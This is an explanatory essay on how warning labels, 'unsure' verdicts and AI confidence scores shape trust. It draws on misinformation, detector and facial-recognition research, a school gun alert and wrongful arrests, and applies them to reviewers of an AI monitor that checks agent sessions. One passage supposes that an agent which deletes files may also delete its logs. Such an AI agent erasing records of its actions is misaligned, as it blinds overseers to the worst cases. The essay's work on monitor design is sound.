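Two studies give evidence against the fear that warnings entrench beliefs. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings had about twice as much effect on false headlines that suited people's politics as on those that didn't. Clayton and colleagues found no sign that people resisted warnings on stories they would like to believe. Smith's complaint about clicks is more convincing, since people in the experiments on probability words also ignored definitions they had to open. Facebook's finding about shares is plausible too, since neither tag in Clayton and colleagues' experiment measurably reduced people's willingness to share. But Facebook's announcement gives no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't tell from it how much better related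 articles worked.

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that warning labels generally reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, by an amount that depends on the label and the content. Their 2024 paper, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, bases the main finding in its title on 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. A high proportion of the false posts in those experiments had labels, whereas most false posts in a real news feed have none. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a warning works on the post that carries it, but an implied truth effect had less chance to appear in them than it would in a real feed.

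### When the checker is unsure

Sometimes a checker examines an item and can't reach a verdict. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied what happens when an AI model reports this. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true, and showed its answers to some of their 2,159 American participants. Its verdicts were lopsided:

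| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines, but its answers didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by people did. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points and willingness to share rose by 10.

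So an "unsure" verdict on a false headline was worse than no verdict. This may be partly because ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that" and only then stated that it had no information, so a hurried reader could take them for mild support. Contrast may also have contributed. ChatGPT had called 22 of the 40 headlines false, and a headline it didn't call false may have looked more credible by comparison, much as an untagged headline does when others are tagged. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

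The evidence for the rise is also weak. It comes from only two headlines and from an analysis that the researchers added after planning the study. The true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT labeled "unsure", 13 were true, so anyone who knew this pattern would have had good reason to treat "unsure" as a sign of truth. Participants had no way to know this, and the researchers report no significant rise in belief for those 13.

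ChatGPT 3.5 is very old, and it answered without searching the web. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT 5.1 with live web search and had it begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The 705 participants rated their trust in a headline, questioned the chatbot about it and then rated the headline again. Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction, even when the chatbot's political leaning differed from the participant's. But people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive, so an inconclusive answer wasn't neutral even with a newer model and a plainer label. Everyone used the chatbot between the two ratings, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the headline for longer.

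"Unsure" verdicts also make it harder to measure a checker's accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzes the headline data and, like DeVerna and colleagues, counts every "unsure" as a wrong answer, which gives ChatGPT an accuracy of 52%. On the 25 headlines where ChatGPT reached a verdict, it was right about 21, or 84%. A vendor could truthfully advertise accuracy calculated the second way for a monitor that reaches no verdict on a third of sessions. Buyers need to see both the accuracy of the verdicts and the share of sessions that have one.

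### Labels on AI-made content

Some platforms now label AI-made images. The label describes where an image came from, not whether the post is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people treat these as separate questions. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post combined a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI-made image. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. For a third group, one in three images was mislabeled, so some photographs had the label and some AI-made images didn't.

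People used the label as a clue to whether the claim was true. They were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images when the image was labeled, judging 84.9% of these posts correctly, compared with 82.1% without a label. They also believed true claims less when the image was labeled. And they were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, which had no label. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without.

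The last of these errors resembles the implied truth effect, but involves an extra mistake. In the headline experiments, the warnings were about whether a headline was true, which was what people were trying to judge. Here, a missing label meant only that a camera had taken the picture, and a real photograph can easily illustrate a lie. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label everything false, or that the labels drew their attention away from older kinds of deception.

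People relied on the labels even though many distrusted them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said afterward that some AI-made images had gone unlabeled. The question may have suggested that answer, but a company still shouldn't assume that reviewers who complain about a monitor have stopped relying on it.

Labels on text have given weaker results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 0.11 points on a six-point scale. Even true headlines were rated lower, which they attribute to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that this study found no spillover to unlabeled headlines. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of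 British adults, also found lower ratings of accuracy but few broader effects.

Labels that warn that content may mislead serve a different purpose from labels that say how it was made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared the two. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of potential to mislead were better at discouraging sharing. Similarly, "Unusual network activity" describes a property of an agent's session, so a reader has to guess whether it is a problem.

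Vague wording avoids some complaints but gives readers less information. Meta first labeled images "Made with AI", then changed the label to "AI info" after users protested that their own pictures had been labeled wrongly. The new label is harder to call false, mainly because it contains almost no claim about the image.

### "Likely AI-generated"

Most of these experiments tested labels that said outright that AI had made something, although a detector can only estimate the probability. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, some people worried that a probability would be hard to interpret, while one group thought it would help users make up their own minds. The researchers call for experiments that tell people how often labels are wrong, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how one could be run. Half of the respondents are told that the system can miss AI content and mislabel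 human work, and then everyone judges the same four posts.

Detectors of AI-written text have used graded verdicts for longer. In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier that labeled text as "very unlikely", "unlikely", "unclear if it is", "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. In OpenAI's own tests, it labeled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

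Those two percentages show how badly a teacher could misread the label. Suppose students hand in 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI. The classifier would label about five of the AI essays "likely AI-generated", along with about seven that students wrote themselves, so the label would be right only 42% of the time. People usually read "likely" as a 59% to 70% chance. The label would be right 70% of the time only if AI wrote about 45% of the essays.

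About 15 of the other 88 essays, or 17%, would be written by AI, compared with 20% of the whole class. The absence of a "likely" label would therefore give a teacher almost no evidence that an essay was honest work.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, reports its verdict (human, AI or mixed) separately from its confidence (uncertain, moderately confident or highly confident). This avoids mixing two scales, but a teacher who sees "AI" next to "uncertain" may remember only the accusation. How teachers read "possibly AI-generated" is largely untested. If they read it as people read "possible" elsewhere, as a 35% to 50% chance, some will see an even chance that the student cheated. The findings on unsure fact-checkers suggest that the "unclear" tier might also change a teacher's opinion, but we can't predict from studies of headlines whether it would help or hurt the student.

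### Checked and clear, not checked, checked without result

An item may have no flag because a check found no problem, because it was never checked, or because a check was inconclusive. An interface that leaves all three cases unlabeled encourages readers to assume that a check found no problem.

Suppose the monitor in the running example has time to read only half of the 100,000 sessions, chosen at random. It flags 2,800 of them and catches 47 or 48 of the 50 problems they contain. The interface shows the remaining 97,200 sessions without a label:

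| State | Sessions | Expected real problems | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, no flag | 47,200 | 2.5 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Not read | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both together, as the reader sees them | 97,200 | 52.5 | 1 in 1,850 |

Of the sessions that the monitor reads and doesn't flag, 18,999 in 19,000 are safe. A manager who applies that rate to every session without a flag will underestimate the risk tenfold, because nearly all of the missed problems are in sessions that the monitor never opened. The software already records which sessions it has read, so it can show the unread ones separately without collecting more data.

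The experiment with "TRUE" stamps suggests marking the sessions that passed. But 47,200 green ticks would be tedious to look at, and a tick could suggest that the session is safe in every respect. It might also make people suspicious of sessions that the monitor simply hasn't reached, as happened to true headlines without a stamp. For a long list, it may be enough to put one line at the top, such as "The monitor has read 50,000 of these 100,000 sessions", and mark the unread ones. On the page for a single session, the label can be more exact:

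| State | Possible label |
|---|---|
| Checked and clear | Monitor read the whole session on May 4. No sign of a data leak. It did not check for false reports. |
| Not checked | The monitor has not read this session. |
| Checked without result | No result: the last 40 minutes of the log are missing. A reviewer needs to look at this session. |

Sessions where a check returned no result need their own mark because they may differ from sessions that nobody checked. Logs can go missing through ordinary faults, but an agent that deletes files may also delete the record of doing so. If that happens even occasionally, sessions with missing logs will contain more problems on average than unread ones, and treating them as clear would hide the worst cases.

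The label for these sessions should begin with the missing result and avoid phrases like "It is possible that the agent leaked data". Even careful wording will probably bias readers one way or the other, since "Unverifiable" also changed people's trust. The company can at least give them a measured rate to go by, if reviewers recover the logs of a random sample and count the real problems. If reviewers find four in 200, the label can add "About 1 in 50 sessions like this one has a real problem". That is 20 times the base rate and, at the earlier example's costs, high enough to justify opening every such session.

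## Check whether stated confidence earns the right amount of trust

Most of the labels in the previous sections described something external, such as a storm, a scan or a headline. An AI model that adds "85% confident" to an answer is rating its own work, as is a monitor that attaches a tier to its flag. A reader can understand such a label perfectly and still accept too many wrong answers or reject too many right ones.

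Trust is appropriate when people accept an AI's output if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) calls this calibrated trust and points out that more trust is not desirable in itself. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 tier A flags, 60 of them real, and decides which ones to pass to an incident team:

| | Real flags accepted (of 60) | False flags accepted (of 40) | Right decisions (of 100) |
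|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 56 |
| Label that only raises trust | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 58 |
| Label that helps tell flags apart | 54 (90%) | 8 (20%) | 86 |

The label in the second row makes the reviewer more trusting but no better at telling real flags from false ones. The share of right decisions still rises slightly, because most tier A flags are real. In tier B, where only 5% are real, the same rise in trust would cut the share of right decisions from 23% to 14%. Anyone testing a label therefore has to report how often people accept real flags and how often they accept false ones, since an average trust rating can go up while decisions get worse.

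### Why a label can change trust without improving it

Even a perfectly calibrated label may contain too little information, as with the radiologist who wrote "may have edema" for every patient. An AI's confidence helps people find its mistakes only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal 1.0. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold over half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

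People may also judge the AI's low-confidence cases no better than the AI does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an early experiment from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants who saw the AI's confidence appropriately accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If both are right half the time on a hard case, choosing one answer over the other doesn't improve accuracy. A reviewer of AI flags has an advantage over these participants, because reading the transcript can reveal something the monitor missed.

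### What people take "confidence" to mean

Readers may also misunderstand what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in at least four ways:

| What "85% confident" might mean | What the reader would then expect |
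|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | This answer contains some mistakes |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The answer is as good as the source |
| Proof that the AI has checked | Nobody needs to check again |

Several people switched between these meanings within one interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous because it removes the reason to verify anything. A reviewer who reads a monitor's "high confidence" this way will treat an unopened flag as a reviewed one, confusing how likely the flag is to be right with whether anyone has checked it. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but the interviews do show that the word "confidence" needs an explanation beside it.

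In June 2025 Warren and colleagues followed up with an experiment on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and some were wrong. A control group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or source icons plus a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

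Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some form of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so people were poor at spotting errors themselves. High confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

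The confidence label shifted people's trust but couldn't have improved it. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so wrong answers had high confidence as often as right ones. The experiment shows how far people follow a confidence label when they first see it, but leaves open whether an accurate label would help them.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. The type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference to trust, but correctness had a very large effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

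### Put the doubt where the errors are

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether a label helps when it does track errors. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, picks one from 24 similar pieces and places it on a board that the person can't see. The AI often just repeated the person's vague description, and in the selected games it picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers showed recorded turns to 210 people in Britain and asked whether they would accept each placement:

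| What people saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong pieces | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

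A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt. The two hedged versions used the same wording and made the AI sound about equally unsure, but only the version that hedged on real errors helped people tell when the AI was right or wrong. Those hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board.

The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, so no working system could place them this well. The AI's own uncertainty was a poor substitute. Of the 42 turns it marked as doubtful, 29 (69%) were wrong. Roughly 64% of all the turns were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. When such a hedge was attached to a right piece, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong pieces without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, which resembles the implied truth effect in the previous section, although chance could explain a difference this small.

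The description in the second row could be written without knowing the right answer. It cut acceptance of wrong pieces by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident, because it gave people something to compare with their instruction. A monitor can do the same by naming the file an agent sent and the address it went to. If the monitor is weak, those details may help a reviewer more than the confidence score.

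Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that hedges can also help when they reflect the model's own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but readers see only the finished text, so their confidence can be less accurate than the model's. The researchers varied the wording of the explanations and then selected the wording that matched the model's confidence on each question. With all three models, readers' confidence became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, though it generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. Before deciding whether a model should hedge in its own words, a company therefore has to measure how well the model's confidence predicts its errors on that particular task.

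### Marking doubt in each word or step

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show where a mistake might be. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search the web.

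Shading individual words to show where the AI was uncertain increased agreement with it from 67% to 73%. Agreement with right answers rose from 83% to 89%, but agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 52% to 57%. The many unshaded words may have looked verified.

Scoring each step left agreement about the same, but people checked other sources less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also felt less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without checking elsewhere. A reviewer could likewise study a monitor's step-by-step scores without opening the log.

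None of the formats significantly changed people's accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Less checking did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking didn't help much. One participant reported verifying every answer carefully and still got only half right. Checking an agent's log should help more, since the log can show directly whether a file left the company. A format that discourages checking would therefore probably do more harm there.

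Small changes in wording can also matter. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the phrase in its title reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than a less personal phrase about uncertainty did. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found much larger differences between phrases. People relied on the AI 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

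These differences are much larger than the 0.15-point difference in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Part of the reason may be the question, because a choice between relying and not relying can flip when a rating on a scale would move only slightly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the wording was also part of the answer itself, where it is harder to miss than a label below a paragraph.

### What a confident mistake costs

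People seem to lose more trust after a confident mistake than after a hedged one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews research on human speakers which found that confident people persuade at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while hedged statements preserve trust better. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees imagined a confidently wrong chatbot and said, "I would probably not use AI again."

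Their experiment found a milder version of this. After participants learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. These averages combine right and wrong answers. High confidence had also generally produced more favourable ratings beforehand, so some of the extra fall may just reflect a higher starting point. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one confident mistake leaves people with less trust than one hedged mistake does.

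People should trust an overconfident AI less, but they may also lose trust in a well-calibrated one. If "85% confident" is accurate, someone who reads ten such answers has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A reader who took the label to mean "verified" will then feel deceived, even though the label implies 15 mistakes in every 100 answers. With a label such as "about 6 in 10 flags like this one are real", the reviewer knows to expect about four false alarms in every ten flags.

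Warren and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should err towards understating its confidence, because following wrong advice seems worse to people than ignoring right advice. For a monitor, missing a real problem is often worse than opening a false flag. In the earlier example, a missed problem cost $2,000 and a false flag cost $20, so protecting the monitor's reputation by understating the chance that a flag is real could be expensive.

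High confidence doesn't always lead people to accept an AI's judgment. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a counterexample in its title. A top-tier flag about an agent is also a confident accusation, so a company should check that reviewers don't dismiss such flags too readily, especially reviewers who work closely with the agent's developers.

### Do labels matter little, or do people need practice?

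The small effects in Warren and colleagues' experiment have two plausible explanations. People may mostly ignore stated confidence and judge an AI by its results. Or they might learn to use stated confidence, but nobody can learn how reliable "high confidence" is from one answer.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, offer the best support for the first explanation. They studied how people respond to a model's stated confidence, its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. After allowing for other factors, stated confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's belief that a prediction was right. It accounted for only 0.5% or less of the variation in whether they agreed with the prediction or switched to it, and for essentially none in how much they said they trusted the model. This is a failure at the last of the five steps from score to action,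 because the change in belief hardly affected what people did. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the study as finding that observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did.

The second explanation has strong support from Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI thought was more common and how confident it was, and then judged whether it was right. The numbers of dots were secretly equal, so only the confidence score could help. Participants learned the outcome after every one of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was distorted in different ways:

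| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten trials, people could barely use an overconfident AI's scores, but by the end they used them about as well as undistorted ones. A ten-trial study would have missed this improvement. Reversed confidence was harder, and 44% of that group failed to learn it, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

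Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that a participant gives it of being right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the participant's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in the score. Someone who takes the score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the participant's surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus *v*. A confident mistake is a large surprise, so it changes both values a lot.

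At the start, participants treated a stated 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, their average *b* had fallen to −1.9, which means they treated a stated 50% as a 13% chance. With the underconfident AI, *b* had risen to 2.5, which means they treated it as a 92% chance. Both changes were in the right direction, because the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it stated 50% and the underconfident AI was almost always right.

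This result is encouraging for monitors, but the task was unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly. Its AUROC works out at about 0.998, far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models. With a weaker signal, people would see many more exceptions and probably learn more slowly. Participants also had to use the score because they had no other information, whereas a reviewer with a transcript could ignore it.

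People also needed feedback to learn which assistant to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that gave no confidence scores. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them on the last question, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the experiments without feedback, people didn't learn to prefer the better assistant. The consistently wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

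Both explanations could be right, depending on whether people get feedback. People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose may never find out whether it was right, so a confidence label may only ever have the small effect it has at first. A reviewer who opens hundreds of flags and finds out how each one turned out can learn how reliable the labels are, as participants in the alarm experiments could. The second explanation therefore seems more likely for reviewers, but only for the tiers they regularly open. They could hold a mistaken belief about the lowest tier indefinitely if they rarely open its flags.

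### A study that could decide

No experiment described here combined repeated use, realistic confidence scores and material that people could inspect themselves. A study that did would follow reviewers through several hundred flags over a few weeks, with time to open only some of the transcripts. One group would see no tiers, another would see tiers that match the monitor's measured precision, and a third would see the same tiers shuffled at random among the flags. Only half of each group would learn how the flags turned out, including the ones they hadn't opened.

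The main measure would be the share of real flags that reviewers accept minus the share of false flags they accept, taken early and late in the study. If labels matter little, this gap will be about the same with accurate tiers as with none, even after weeks of feedback. If people need practice, the gap will be similar at first and then widen among reviewers who have both accurate tiers and feedback. The shuffled tiers would show how much reviewers follow a label that contains no information, and whether feedback teaches them to stop.

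The study would need to be large. With about 42 people per group, Poelitz and colleagues could detect that a precise description widened this gap by 21 points. Detecting a 5-point change with the same method would take about 17 times as many people, or many more judgements from each person. Halfway through the study, the researchers could also make real problems ten times rarer without changing the tiers, to see how long experienced reviewers keep trusting a label that is no longer accurate.

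## Keep the tier attached when an alert is passed on

The people a reviewer contacts about a flag have less practice with the tiers than the reviewer does, and often they never see the tier. Suppose a tier B flag reads "Small chance (about 5%) that the agent sent customer data outside the company". The reviewer emails a manager about "a possible data leak", and the manager, now treating a 5% chance as something that happened, asks the legal team what to do about "the leak".

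The best-documented cases of this come from schools and police departments, because lawsuits and an official inquiry have traced who told whom. In the three cases below, police detained innocent people.

### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for guns in footage from security cameras. Baltimore County in Maryland had installed it in all its public schools by spring 2024. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and the software flagged a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

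| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

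Police drew their guns on Allen. He and three other students sued in November 2026. They allege that officers ordered them onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. One of the three people who canceled the alert worked with the police department, so somebody there knew 17 minutes before the first officer arrived that there was no threat.

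According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which a person zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who had already cleared the grounds. The students allege that the principal also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not change when the alert was cancelled.

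The design had two faults. First, the same alert served two purposes. Under the district's rules, its safety office validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only about the valid ones, while principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes". But a picture of a possible gun looks like a reason to call the police, even when it is sent only for awareness. Second, the cancellation didn't reach everyone relying on the alert. The principal overlooked it, and a message to the original recipients can't reach anyone they have told since.

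The report to the officers had also become more definite than the alert. The district stresses that the software flags objects, not people, but the officers were looking for a suspicious person, and the report no longer described the weapon as only possible.

Anyone who knew the system's record would have been more doubtful. Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged. The schools still received thousands of alerts in two years, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts, and fewer than four of those would require a call to the police.

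The students allege that over 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures don't prove this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But someone deciding whether to send armed officers needs to know what share of alerts require them. The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. Both numbers could be correct, because few alerts may score that high, but a person who saw only the 90% would badly overestimate the need for police.

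The harm came from what happened to the alert after the first two minutes. School officials and Omnilert said the technology worked as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner, and that fairly describes those two minutes, when the software found a possible threat and people checked it.

### A warning in capital letters

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. In March 2019, Detroit police investigating the theft of five watches asked the Michigan State Police to run such a search on a blurry image from the shop's camera. The search produced a report that named Robert Williams.

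Most of what follows comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a university legal clinic filed for Williams, so it is one side's account. The report had a warning that it was "NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION", with "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" in red. It also stated that police needed to investigate further before they had probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It left out the software's score and the other candidates.

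A detective then showed six photographs to a security consultant. She hadn't been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same footage. Another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. She picked Williams. The same day, the detective who had shown her the photographs wrote in his request for an arrest warrant that facial recognition "came back with a hit". He left out the warning, the poor quality of the image and that the consultant wasn't an eyewitness. A magistrate approved the warrant, and in January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

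Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed the detective's "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He also said the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself.

The department could have withdrawn the lead in September 2019, when it adopted a policy that banned facial recognition in non-violent theft cases. Williams' lawyers allege that it didn't make detectives apply the new rules to searches they had already done. Police arrested Williams more than three months after the policy began. A company that retires an unreliable monitor could make the same mistake if it leaves the monitor's old flags open.

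### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The investigating officer sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer recorded in his notes "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers allege that the email contained no warning and mentioned no other candidates. The officer used the same sentence in his warrant application.

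The software turns each face into a set of numbers, and its score measures how close two sets are. Suppose a database holds 38.5 million photographs, about as many as Florida's FACES system held in 2022, and one in a million strangers' photographs would score 93% or more against the picture. About 38 strangers would then reach that score. If the culprit is in the database and also scores that high, a person chosen at random from this group has about a 1 in 40 chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, the chance is zero, even though the strangers still score 93% or more.

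The officer also had a lineup that seemed to confirm the match. The restaurant's manager, who hadn't seen most of what happened, picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and the police had chosen the other five photographs because they looked like Dillon. So even though he was innocent, he was likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup did.

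Such a lineup can add little evidence of guilt. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 70% of the time and a close lookalike 60% of the time. Picking Dillon would then raise the chance that he is guilty from 2.5% to only about 2.9%. If the police had found him some other way, and a witness would pick an innocent man like him only 10% of the time, the same pick would raise it to about 15%.

Dillon's lawyers allege that the warrant application also omitted evidence in his favor. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, was unlikely to be one. License plate readers hadn't recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Police arrested him in August 2024 and he spent a night in jail, but the case was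 eventually dropped.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, was a defendant in the original lawsuit but not in the amended one. In its response, it blamed "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It said that results are "never 'matches'", that police must investigate independently, and that only an officer who treats a result as probable cause is liable. It also said that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police requires officers to be trained before using the system.

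This is right about what the officer should have done, but it doesn't explain how "match" got into his notes. If Dillon's lawyers are correct, the word came from a colleague at another agency. The officer also received the result by email and didn't run the search himself, so a rule about training users might not have covered him.

### Labels, training, pressure or missing rules

The wording became more definite in all three cases. The last two rows rely partly on the plaintiffs' accounts:

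| Case | What the detector or its report supported | What people wrote or heard later |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | An object that might be a gun, canceled after two minutes | "A suspicious person with a weapon" |
| Williams | "Investigative lead only" | "A hit" |
| Dillon | A candidate with a similar face | "A 93% match", then a man "identified" by facial recognition |

Unclear labels explain only part of this. "93% match" is a misleading label, but the warning on the Williams report was very clear. It failed because it stayed on that report, while the magistrate relied on the detective's summary. In an article for NACDL, the American association of criminal defense lawyers, Clare Garvie (2023) notes that warrant applications often don't mention that police used facial recognition at all.

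Poor training probably contributed. The inspector general couldn't verify that Kenwood's administrators had attended training, because investigators received no attendance logs. Williams' lawyers allege that the detective in his case had no training in facial recognition. Baltimore County retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. That may help a principal remember to call the safety office first, but it won't make a cancellation easier to see behind an enlarged picture.

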